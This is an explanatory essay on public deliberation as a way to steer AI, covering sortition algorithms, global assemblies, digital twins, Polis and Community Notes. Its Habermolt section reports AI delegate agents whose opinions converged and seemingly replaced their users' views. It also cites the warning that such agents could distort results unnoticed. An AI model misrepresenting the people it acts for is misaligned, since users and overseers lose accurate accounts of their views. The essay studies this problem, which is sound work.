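# Collective sense-making and shared human goals as a way to set the direction of AI

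## What the proposal is and where it came from

Collective sense-making is the process by which many people build a shared understanding of a situation, including where they disagree. Since about 2023, a loose network of political theorists, AI researchers and civic technologists has proposed using it to set the direction of AI. Large and divided populations would learn about AI together, work out which goals they share, and hold the companies and governments that develop AI to those goals. The proposal is partly a reaction to how few people decide that direction now. A small number of companies build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), a few governments fund or regulate them, and nearly everyone else encounters the technology only as a finished product.

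A recent version comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She starts from a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. She points out that the statement mentions society once, as a beneficiary. She wants a global consultation on what AI is for, which would ask ordinary people what they want the technology to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it.

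### Three claims

The proposal bundles together three claims, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others:

1. Large populations can reach an informed common understanding of AI.
2. They share goals for it.
3. Those goals can bind the people who build and govern AI.

People can share a common understanding without agreeing. Two people who disagree about whether chatbots should give medical advice have one if each knows what the systems can do, what the other fears, and roughly how many people stand on each side. The usual doubt is whether the public can follow the technical detail, and even supporters partly share it. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports on a public consultation that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang ran with OpenAI. Siddarth thought organisers could not ask people off the street to design tests for AI models.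 Huang thought that experts know what is feasible to test, but that the public's worries should still count. So the proposal is defensible as a way for the public to set priorities, but not to do the engineering.

The idea of shared goals has older opponents. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that parties manufacture the popular will much as advertisers manufacture demand, and the political scientist William Riker considered the "common good" an illusion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contends that humanity's top-level goals emerge from the way billions of people argue, persuade and imitate one another, without any institution choosing them, and that AI systems increasingly filter which ideas reach whom. If that is right, anyone who measures the public's goals today is partly measuring the effect of AI products. The goals are still real, but a single survey is weak evidence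 of them, and how people arrived at their views also matters. Some supporters don't assume agreement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines the "will of humanity" as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures, and many of those preferences can conflict.

Landemore hopes for a global AI constitution but does not expect courts to enforce it. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments invoke and campaigners cite, and which violators lose some reputation for ignoring. The constitution's force would therefore depend on its legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even if they disagree with it. *Political Legitimacy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to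 the sociologist Max Weber, an order is legitimate if people have faith in it. Weber thought such faith produced steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. In the normative sense, an order is legitimate if it meets some standard that justifies its power.

Landemore's argument needs both a fair process, which is supposed to justify the constitution, and widespread belief in that process, because only that belief would deter defection. She also lists harder penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from preferential deals on chips. These depend on a coalition to impose them, and by her own account none exists yet.

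### Aligning a model and aligning a society

AI researchers use "alignment" for the narrower task of making an AI system behave as humans intend or value. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats a list of possible targets that the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up in 2020: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These targets can easily differ. When a student instructs a chatbot to write an essay, the intention may be to pass a course, the student's interest may lie in learning to write, and the values of the society that pays for the school may count against the request. A developer can serve each user's instructions and intentions perfectly without anyone having decided what chatbots are for in schools.

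Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that systems that each do what their operators want can still produce harm through competition and feedback between them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of recommender systems, which can do what their operators intend while working against the interests of the wider society. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue that even a perfectly aligned system can do serious harm in a legal system or an economy that is unprepared for it. They call the work of preparing society "reverse alignment".

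Großmann's account of why targets are hard to specify shows what the proposal would have to deliver, though he is not a supporter of it. He describes a normative problem of deciding what the target should be, an epistemic problem of knowing what people want and what an action will lead to, and a dynamic problem that arises if the target moves, perhaps because AI moved it. Deliberation addresses the normative problem, and a shared understanding of the facts addresses the epistemic one. The only obvious remedy for the dynamic problem is to ask people again.

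He also objects that a fair process for choosing values only moves the difficulty, because somebody must now define a fair process. Somebody must, but that may be easier than agreeing on values. People who will never agree on values sometimes agree on a procedure, and the losers of most elections accept the result. The procedure also need not be confined to training. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats alignment as one component of collective control and looks for points throughout an AI system's development where a group could have a say.

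### Deliberation, from Habermas to Fishkin

Most of the theory comes from deliberative democracy, a family of views on which a collective decision gets its authority from both the vote and the reasons people exchange beforehand. Deliberation here means weighing reasons and evidence with others before forming a judgement.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most demanding account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his rules for genuine argument: anyone able to speak and act may take part; anyone may question a claim, introduce one, or voice a need; and nobody may coerce another participant out of doing so. These rules leave only what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Under a parallel principle for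 law, statutes are legitimate only if they could win the assent of all citizens in a legally organised process of discussion.

For AI, "everyone it might affect" is nearly all of humanity, which no organiser can assemble. Every real process is therefore an approximation, and much of the dispute is over how good the approximation has to be. Habermas also pictured opinion passing from an informal public sphere of associations and everyday debate into parliament, which turns it into law. William Scheuerman objected that Habermas never explains where the public sphere and parliament meet or how opinion gets from one to the other. The objection is stronger for AI, because many of the important decisions are made inside companies, which have no parliament for public opinion to reach.

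The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin turned the ideal into a practical method, which he traces to Athens in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019). When the Athenians restored their democracy after the disasters of the Peloponnesian War, they added a rule that a decree of the Assembly could become law only if a body of citizens, drawn by lot, spent a day hearing the arguments for and against it and then approved it by majority. The modern descendant is the mini-public, a small group that organisers choose to mirror a population and deliberate on its behalf. A random sample's precision depends mainly on the size of the sample, not the size of the population, so 500 people can represent a city or a continent with much the same margin of error, a little over four percentage points.

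Fishkin's own design, the Deliberative Poll, surveys a random sample before and after its members receive balanced information and deliberate. He uses the second survey to infer only what the population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. This inference requires a sample that matches the population in attitudes as well as demographics, and a discussion in which people hear the arguments on both sides, learn something, and end with reasons for their views that an outsider can identify.

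Even when all of that holds, most of the population has not deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why those people should defer to conclusions they do not share and had no part in reaching, a problem that better sampling does not solve.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Lafont's question is part of a more general problem. Fishkin argues that democratic reformers want political equality (every view counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation, and that existing institutions tend to secure two of these at the expense of the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each pair.

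- **Equality and participation, without deliberation:** a mass vote. Millions turn out and each ballot counts once, but a single voter has little incentive to study the question. Fishkin thinks that a century of reforms, from referendums to mass primaries, has handed people power on just these terms.
- **Participation and deliberation, without equality:** an open online forum. Anyone with access can join and the arguments can go deep, but access is unequal and organised interests can take over.
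- **Equality and deliberation, without participation:** a Deliberative Poll. Everyone has the same chance of selection and the sample thinks hard, while almost the entire population stays at home.

This is a pattern observed in institutions, not a theorem, so a new institution could in principle be an exception. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman designed one, Deliberation Day, in which the whole population would deliberate instead of a sample, but no country has adopted it. Much recent work on AI and democracy is an attempt to overcome the trilemma with fewer resources, using software that lets thousands of people respond to one another's statements, or language models that draft text for large groups to accept or amend. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, present AI mediation as a possible way to ease the trade-offs but leave open whether it can be fair and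 trustworthy enough.

The trilemma does not account for time, which may be the tighter constraint. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its system for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and experts debated the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation and produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result. It is one of the best examples of affected people jointly deciding what an algorithm should aim for. The process took 20 years, whereas developers of frontier AI release new models every few months.

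### Sense-making, collective intelligence and the groups of 2023

Deliberative theory usually starts from a question that somebody has already framed. Much of the disagreement about AI is over what is happening, and here the proposal draws on research on organisations. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sense-making as turning circumstances into a situation that people comprehend in words and that serves as "a springboard into action". This description does not require the words to be accurate. A group can arrive at a shared understanding that is useful for action but wrong, so the proposal has to specify an *informed* understanding.

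The step from organisations to whole populations is also an analogy. Colleagues in a firm share an employer and much of the same context, while citizens often do not know what their neighbours think. Weyl and colleagues partly blame online platforms, which hide from users which communities see and accept the same material.

Collective intelligence, the remaining source, is a broader idea. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that Siddarth and Huang founded in early 2023, uses the term for the technologies, processes and institutions that expand a group's capacity to construct shared goals and cooperate towards them. Markets and nation-state democracies are examples. The group argues in its founding paper that these inherited systems cannot cope with technologies that alter whole societies, and describes this failure as a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress,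 participation and safety. Fishkin's separate trilemma concerns how people decide together, so it falls entirely within participation.

According to the paper, each existing camp gives up one of the three goods:

| Path | What it gives up | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Venture-funded AI start-ups optimising for growth |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Global surveillance to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology |
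| Shared stagnation | Progress | Calls to halt investment in technology |

The group wanted a "fourth path" that keeps all three. It set out to find better ways to surface and combine what people want (value elicitation) and to remake the institutions that build technology, for example through companies that cap investors' returns. The paper argues well that each camp gives something up, but it does much less to show that a fourth path exists. It accepts that trade-offs will remain and asks only that people make them with good information about consequences and preferences.

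Within months, in June 2023, the group ran its first "alignment assembly" with OpenAI, which produced a ranked list of the risks from AI that most concerned the American public. The same month, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for applying selection by lot to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. OpenAI also paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came near the scale OpenAI's reach would allow.

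The Collective Intelligence Project now describes its work as a loop, in which public input leads to shared norms, the norms lead to tests of AI models, the tests lead to changes in the models' behaviour, and the process then returns to the public. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports that AI companies and several governments have used the results, but says of AI oversight in general that "usable leverage remains limited". In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called the field of work on AI and democracy "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

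In practice the proposal has several steps. Organisers choose participants, map their opinions, and bring some or all of them together to deliberate. People or software then draft statements that opposing sides can accept, and a voting or scoring rule combines many judgements into one result. Somebody also has to define what would make that result a shared goal. Developers, legislators and diplomats then act on it or ignore it. An early error, such as a skewed sample, affects every later step.

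## Choosing who takes part

Organisers of a public process on AI can find participants in roughly three ways. They can invite anyone who wants to come, recruit an online sample that matches the population on a few traits, or draw names by lot. All three depend on people agreeing to take part, and those who agree differ from those who don't.

An open invitation costs little to issue and formally excludes nobody, but turnout depends on who hears about it, who has a free evening and who already cares. The Global Assembly, a civil-society project on climate change, took this approach in 2021 when it let anyone anywhere run a local event with the same learning materials as its main panel. The political theorist John Dryzek calls the UN's consultations before its 2015 development goals "haphazard and largely inconsequential" in his foreword to the project's evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate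 and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023). An open call about AI would presumably attract enthusiasts, people alarmed by AI and people whose employers have a stake in it.

To build a stratified online sample, organisers divide the population into groups, such as women under 30 in one region, and recruit a set number from each, usually from people who have signed up to answer surveys. Global Dialogues, a recurring worldwide consultation on AI, finds its participants in roughly this way. The method gets the mix of ages and regions right, but everyone in the sample is online and willing to fill in questionnaires. That flaw is tolerable on most subjects but worse for AI, because comfort with software probably affects what people think of it.

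Sortition, or selection by lottery, is harder for interest groups to capture because only people who receive a random invitation can volunteer, but it is slower and more expensive.

### From 60,000 invitations to 110 seats

Ideally, organisers draw names from the whole population and everyone has the same chance of being chosen. In practice, only 2 to 5% of people agree to take part when asked. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how the lottery for Climate Assembly UK dealt with this low response rate. Climate Assembly UK was a citizens' assembly, a panel chosen by lot that hears experts, deliberates over several days and writes recommendations.

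1. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such lotteries, wrote to 30,000 random households, which held an estimated 60,000 eligible people.
2. About 2.9% of them, 1,715 people, volunteered.
3. The organisers set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for each sex, age group, level of education and so on.
4. A selection algorithm drew a panel of 110 from the volunteers.

The second step introduces self-selection bias. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates. Quotas can correct imbalances in the traits that organisers measure, but only if enough people from each group volunteer. Only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, too few to fill that group's proportional share of 6.5 seats on the panel. A pool of the same size that mirrored the population would have included about 100 of them. An assembly on AI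 would probably also attract too few indifferent people, and indifference is a view on how much effort society should spend on AI.

Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations. A panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may have hardly any young women. The remedy in the 2020 paper is to estimate each volunteer's probability of volunteering, *q*, by comparing the pool with a general population survey, and then to select volunteers with a chance proportional to 1/*q*. Someone whose type volunteers 1% of the time is three times as likely to be selected from the pool as someone whose type volunteers 3% of the time. This offsets the difference in volunteering rates, so everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of a seat. The estimate of *q* uses only recorded traits, so if people who distrust institutions throw away the invitation letter at every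 age and level of education, the weights won't correct for their absence.

### Why some volunteers had almost no chance

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of being selected, and how unequal depends on the algorithm. Suppose 30 people volunteer for two seats. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, as well as one person under 40 and one over 40. The pair must then be either an older graduate and a younger non-graduate, or a younger graduate and an older non-graduate. The pool has 20 older graduates but only one younger non-graduate, so none of the 20 can serve unless that person does.

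| Volunteers | Number | Scarcest trait first | Lowest chance as high as possible | Every valid pair equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older graduates | 20 | 1% each | 4% each | 2.5% each |
| Younger graduates | 5 | 16% each | 4% each | 10% each |
| Older non-graduates | 4 | 20% each | 5% each | 12.5% each |
| Younger non-graduate | 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Without quotas, everyone would have a 6.7% chance of being selected. The first method in the table fills seats one at a time. It draws one of the five non-graduates at random, then looks for someone who fits the remaining quotas. An older graduate can get in only if the younger non-graduate is drawn, which happens one time in five, so each of the 20 older graduates has a 1% chance.

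Real lotteries worked in a similar way until recently. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested the Sortition Foundation's old algorithm on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer's was at most 0.03%. The people with the lowest chances had several over-represented traits, like the older graduates in the example.

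Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, it picks the pair with the younger non-graduate 80% of the time, which raises each older graduate's chance from 1% to 4%. A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then finds the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it, and repeats until no other panel would help. The last step is a random draw from the finished lottery. In the assembly with 110 seats, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%, and across all ten assemblies it was between 26% and 65% of an equal share. For one assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that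 their chance was 4.7%.

Evening out the chances also rewards lying. Organisers mostly rely on what volunteers report about themselves, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that anyone who guesses which traits are scarce can claim them. If one older graduate in the example pretends to be a younger non-graduate, their chance of selection under LEXIMIN rises from 4% to about 40%. Organisers can easily check a date of birth but not an opinion about AI, so quotas on attitudes are the easiest to game.

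LEXIMIN also ends up with a lottery over only a few panels, so some volunteers may never be able to serve together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead give every valid panel an equal chance, as in the last column of the table. Their method gives the same result as picking names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes. It ran on 78 of 86 real lotteries. The panels tend to contain a wider mix of trait combinations than LEXIMIN's, but individual chances are less equal. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm resists lying better. In a pool as small as the example, though, the same lie still raises a volunteer's chance of selection from 2.5% to about 33%.

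For a national assembly, the lottery itself is nearly a solved problem. The response rate is still a problem, and so is the choice of which traits get a quota, which somebody has to make before any algorithm runs.

### When the population is everyone

There is no list of everyone in the world to draw names from, so the Global Assembly, which wanted 100 members to deliberate on climate change, began by choosing places. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population density, which fell in 49 countries. China and India had 18 points each, and most of the other countries had one. Local organisations near each point, called community hosts, each recruited a few candidates. A second lottery then chose the 100 members from 675 candidates to match the world's population by sex, age, education, region and attitude to climate change.

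The members were a good match on paper. Half were women, and 32% did not think climate change was a global crisis, against a target of 33%. According to *The Core Assembly*, the Global Assembly's own account, hosts mostly found candidates by talking to people on the street or knocking on doors. But Curato and colleagues interviewed members who had known their hosts from language courses or earlier work, and some who called them friends, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Hosts had reasons for this, since Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places and one host in Latin America considered it unsafe to approach strangers. Still, people who know somebody at an NGO are not a random sample of their town, and the second lottery could not correct that.

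A third of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions. They suspect that the choice of experts narrowed the debate. Hosts also found sceptics hard to recruit, so they may have filled the quota with people whose doubts were mild.

English was the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Some translators reduced a long personal story to one sentence, and a member who understood Hindi noticed one giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed. The meetings were online, so some members had to travel at night to somewhere with electricity and an internet connection. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The evaluators deliberately interviewed disadvantaged members, so these difficulties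 were probably less common in the assembly than in their report. Still, people whom the technology has barely reached will contribute least to any global process on AI that meets online.

Selection can do even less for people who cannot speak freely. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event, and some organisers took legal advice because official approval could take a year. People who refuse out of fear are missing from the pool, and those who accept may keep their real views to themselves, but in both cases their country can still appear to be represented.

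The Global Assembly showed that 100 people from very different places can learn and deliberate together for 11 weeks, but they were not a random sample of humanity. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and one member can't represent a country. The organisers hope to use 1,000 locations next time, which would shrink the margin to about three percentage points but would not fix the recruitment problems.

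### Software in place of people

Members of the Global Assembly each spent 68 hours on it. Few people can spare that much time once, let alone for every decision about AI that affects them. This is the main argument for letting software take part. The software could be a simulated respondent, a language model that answers as a particular person or type of person would, or a delegate that a real person sets up to deliberate for them.

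Early results for simulating people looked strong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes how Park and colleagues built "digital twins" of about 1,000 people by giving a model a two-hour interview with each person. The twins matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar figure, 88%, for twins built from long questionnaires.

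Much of that accuracy has little to do with the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins and the people they model the same questions in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twin and human averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins estimated the average human answer about as well as a survey of ten people.

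Ahn and colleagues explain the gap. They split each answer into the average that people give to that question and the individual's deviation from it. In all four of their datasets, predicting the average for everybody beat the language model. Yet 61% of the variation in the deviations persisted when people answered again weeks later, so the deviations were not just noise. Most of that stable part concerned how a person felt about a specific question, and the model recovered about a tenth of it. For support for policies, the kind of question that matters here, it recovered about a quarter. Richer profiles and fine-tuning on human answers did not fix this, and the newer models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Stronger models have come out since and may improve on these figures.

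The errors can also understate distrust. In a survey about trust in health care, *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that twins' answers clustered around the middle and showed much less distrust than real people's on some questions. A consultation on AI with the same bias would make the companies it was meant to guide look more trusted than they are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish separately, for each thing they want to measure, whether twins can replace human data. That requires asking real people first, so simulation is more useful for testing a questionnaire than for replacing the public.

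*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent acts as a delegate for a real person. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges that memory sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that compete to become the group's position. The user can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email flags an action that may have misrepresented them.

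In use, the agents' opinions converged. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.65), and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's own view of a subject was replacing the user's. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but given how alike the opinions were, it is more likely that many never read them.

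The deeper objection is that a simulation is neither consent nor participation, however accurate it is. Even a perfect prediction that someone would accept a rule does not mean they have accepted it. Low and colleagues note that people whom a model simulates have no way to see, sanction or correct what it does in their name. They also warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort a result while making participation look broad. Deliberation is also supposed to change minds, but someone whose agent attended has not heard the other side and has no more reason to accept the outcome than before.

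Habermolt's users agreed to let agents represent them, which answers part of the objection. Voters also let politicians act without asking them each time, but politicians' votes are public, and journalists and opponents do much of the monitoring. Only the user knows whether an agent has misrepresented their opinion, and checking takes the attention that the agent was supposed to save. It would be more defensible for an agent to tell its user which of many open questions deserve their time, and let the user form the opinion.

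## Mapping the opinions of thousands of people

A citizens' assembly of 110 people can talk together over several weekends, but 10,000 people cannot all hear one another. A collective response system replaces most of the talking with voting. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software uses the votes to identify who agrees with whom and about what.

The best-known system is Polis, an open-source program that dates from 2012. The non-profit Computational Democracy Project maintains it. Taiwan's government has used it to draft regulations, and Anthropic has used it to gather principles for a language model. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The largest, for the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, drew more than 33,000 people and two million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants, and a typical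 first visit lasted about four minutes, long enough for 28 votes.

### From votes to a map

An organiser starts a Polis conversation with a question and some opening statements, usually about 23. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters.

Nobody can reply to anybody else. Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders, defends this on the grounds that most people on social media read without ever writing, so a system that runs on clicks can include people whom a discussion thread would miss. He gave a more mathematical reason in a 2016 post that Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes: without replies, every contribution fits into a matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. A very small one might look like this:

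| | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | +1 (agree) | −1 (disagree) | not seen |
| Participant 2 | +1 | not seen | +1 |
| Participant 3 | not seen | +1 | −1 |
| Participant 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 (pass) |

The next step needs a complete table, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes cast on that statement. It counts participant 3, who never saw statement A, as agreeing with it.

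Each row is now a list of numbers, which places the participant at a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are statements. Polis uses principal component analysis to draw this space on a screen. This method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the next-largest spread. These two directions become the axes of a map on which people who voted alike tend to appear close together.

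A two-dimensional map of opinions necessarily leaves out some information. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a conversation about Uber in Taiwan. The first axis, which separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, captured 22% of the variation in votes, and the second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%. Some of the remaining 72% was presumably noise, but some was real disagreement that the map couldn't show.

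Polis then sorts the participants into opinion groups with a standard method called k-means clustering, which places a centre for each group so that people are as close as possible to their nearest centre. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them. Because it never tries a single group, it would divide even a population that agreed about nearly everything.

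### Rewarding agreement across groups

If Polis ranked statements by total support, the largest group could fill the top of the list on its own. Bridging systems rank statements by support across opposed groups instead. Polis does this with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

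**score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)**

Small and colleagues give this formula, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains it in words. The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and their effect shrinks as votes come in. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

Suppose that a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

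| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 agree | 4 agree | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 52 agree | 14 agree | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

Statement 2 ranks first although 14 fewer people agree with it. This is because multiplication lets a very low number in one group lower the product sharply, however strongly the other group agrees, which gives a united minority something close to a veto.

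A statement that nobody has voted on scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, more than statement 1 scores with 80% support, so anyone who reads the ranking also has to check how many people voted. A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it splits the 80 people into groups of 50 and 30, statement 1 has 48 supporters in the first and 28 in the second, while statement 2 has 45 and 7. Statement 1 now scores 0.19 and statement 2 scores 0.15, so their order reverses even though nobody has changed a vote.

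The Computational Democracy Project accepts that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. This matters in practice because Gelauff found that the groups are unstable. Polis redraws its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous version, so the final groups partly depend on the order of events. When Gelauff recomputed them from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. He doesn't claim his version is more correct, but he advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. They could at least check whether the top statements stay at the top under several reasonable groupings.

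### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses bridging on a much larger scale and without sorting people into groups. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model when the company was still called Twitter:

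**predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>**

Here *u* is a rater and *n* is a note. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i<sub>u</sub> is how lenient the rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of the midpoint and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for viewpoint. A note qualifies for publication if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, and the model labels it unhelpful if i<sub>n</sub> is −0.08 or below. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses the same thresholds.

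The program is not given data on who is on the left or the right. It infers all these numbers from the ratings by looking for values that predict those ratings well. Shops and streaming services use the same technique, called matrix factorisation, to recommend products. The program also penalises large values, and the penalty on i<sub>n</sub> is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so it attributes a rating to viewpoint wherever it can.

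Suppose 90 raters on the left call a note helpful and ten on the right call it unhelpful. The raters' viewpoints can explain every rating, so i<sub>n</sub> stays near zero and the note remains unpublished, even though 90% of raters called it helpful. If raters on both sides call it helpful, their viewpoints can't explain the agreement, so i<sub>n</sub> rises.

Wojcik and colleagues had better evidence for bridging than exists for most similar tools. In a survey experiment in late 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority vote of 84%, the reduction was 22%. Republicans found the model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points. In the next survey, the effect on agreement was smaller, at 26%.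 These are a company's tests of its own product, and they rely on readers being more or less misinformed about facts, so a statement about what AI should be for can't be tested the same way.

Community Notes does not require choosing a number of groups, but it models disagreement along a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 72% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 12% of those furthest out on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a one-line model cannot show that people at one end of the second line supported them. Views on AI could easily divide in the same way, with trust in companies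 or governments mattering more than party. A system that modelled only one divide would then misjudge what counts as bridging.

Bridging also fails if one side doesn't take part. X publishes 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute the difference to a shortage of ratings, because the Greek figure rises to 11.7% when they hold the number of ratings per note constant. Even with a good algorithm, an international consultation on AI would need enough participants in every language.

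### Who votes on what

Gelauff found that in Polis conversations where participants could keep adding statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. The map therefore depends heavily on the averages filled in for missing votes. These averages pull anyone who has cast few votes towards the middle, so somebody who left early looks like a moderate.

Polis drops people with fewer than seven votes. For everyone else, it multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on, so someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues describe this correction as somewhat ad hoc and hope to try better methods. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, makes the more basic objection that filling gaps attributes views to people who never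 expressed them. This objection also applies to simulated respondents. He makes the same point about Remesh, a commercial system that also collects short answers and votes but fills the gaps with more sophisticated predictions.

If people see only a fraction of the statements, the results depend heavily on which ones the software shows them. Polis picks statements at random but gives much better odds to those that are new, that help to separate the groups, or that people have already agreed with. The designers want to use participants' limited time well and help consensus to emerge. According to Gelauff, a statement that its first ten voters all supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as an equally divisive one that they all rejected. By the same formula, if the first five people to see a statement all press pass, a brand-new statement is almost 500 times as likely to appear as that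 one. Those five people may have found the statement confusing or just not cared about it.

From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made Polis ignore these weights and show all statements with equal probability. This makes conversations from different years harder to compare, but Gelauff suggests that researchers could use it as a natural experiment to measure how much the weights matter.

Timing has a similar effect. Participants who come early miss later statements unless they return, and only 8.5% demonstrably come back for a second session, so statements from the first days collect more votes. The bonus for new statements offsets part of this, and Small and colleagues proposed emailing participants when new ones appear. Organisers also shape the selection. In Gelauff's data, they rejected about 45% of submitted statements, although a few very large conversations account for much of that.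 The designers admit that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on well-meaning moderators.

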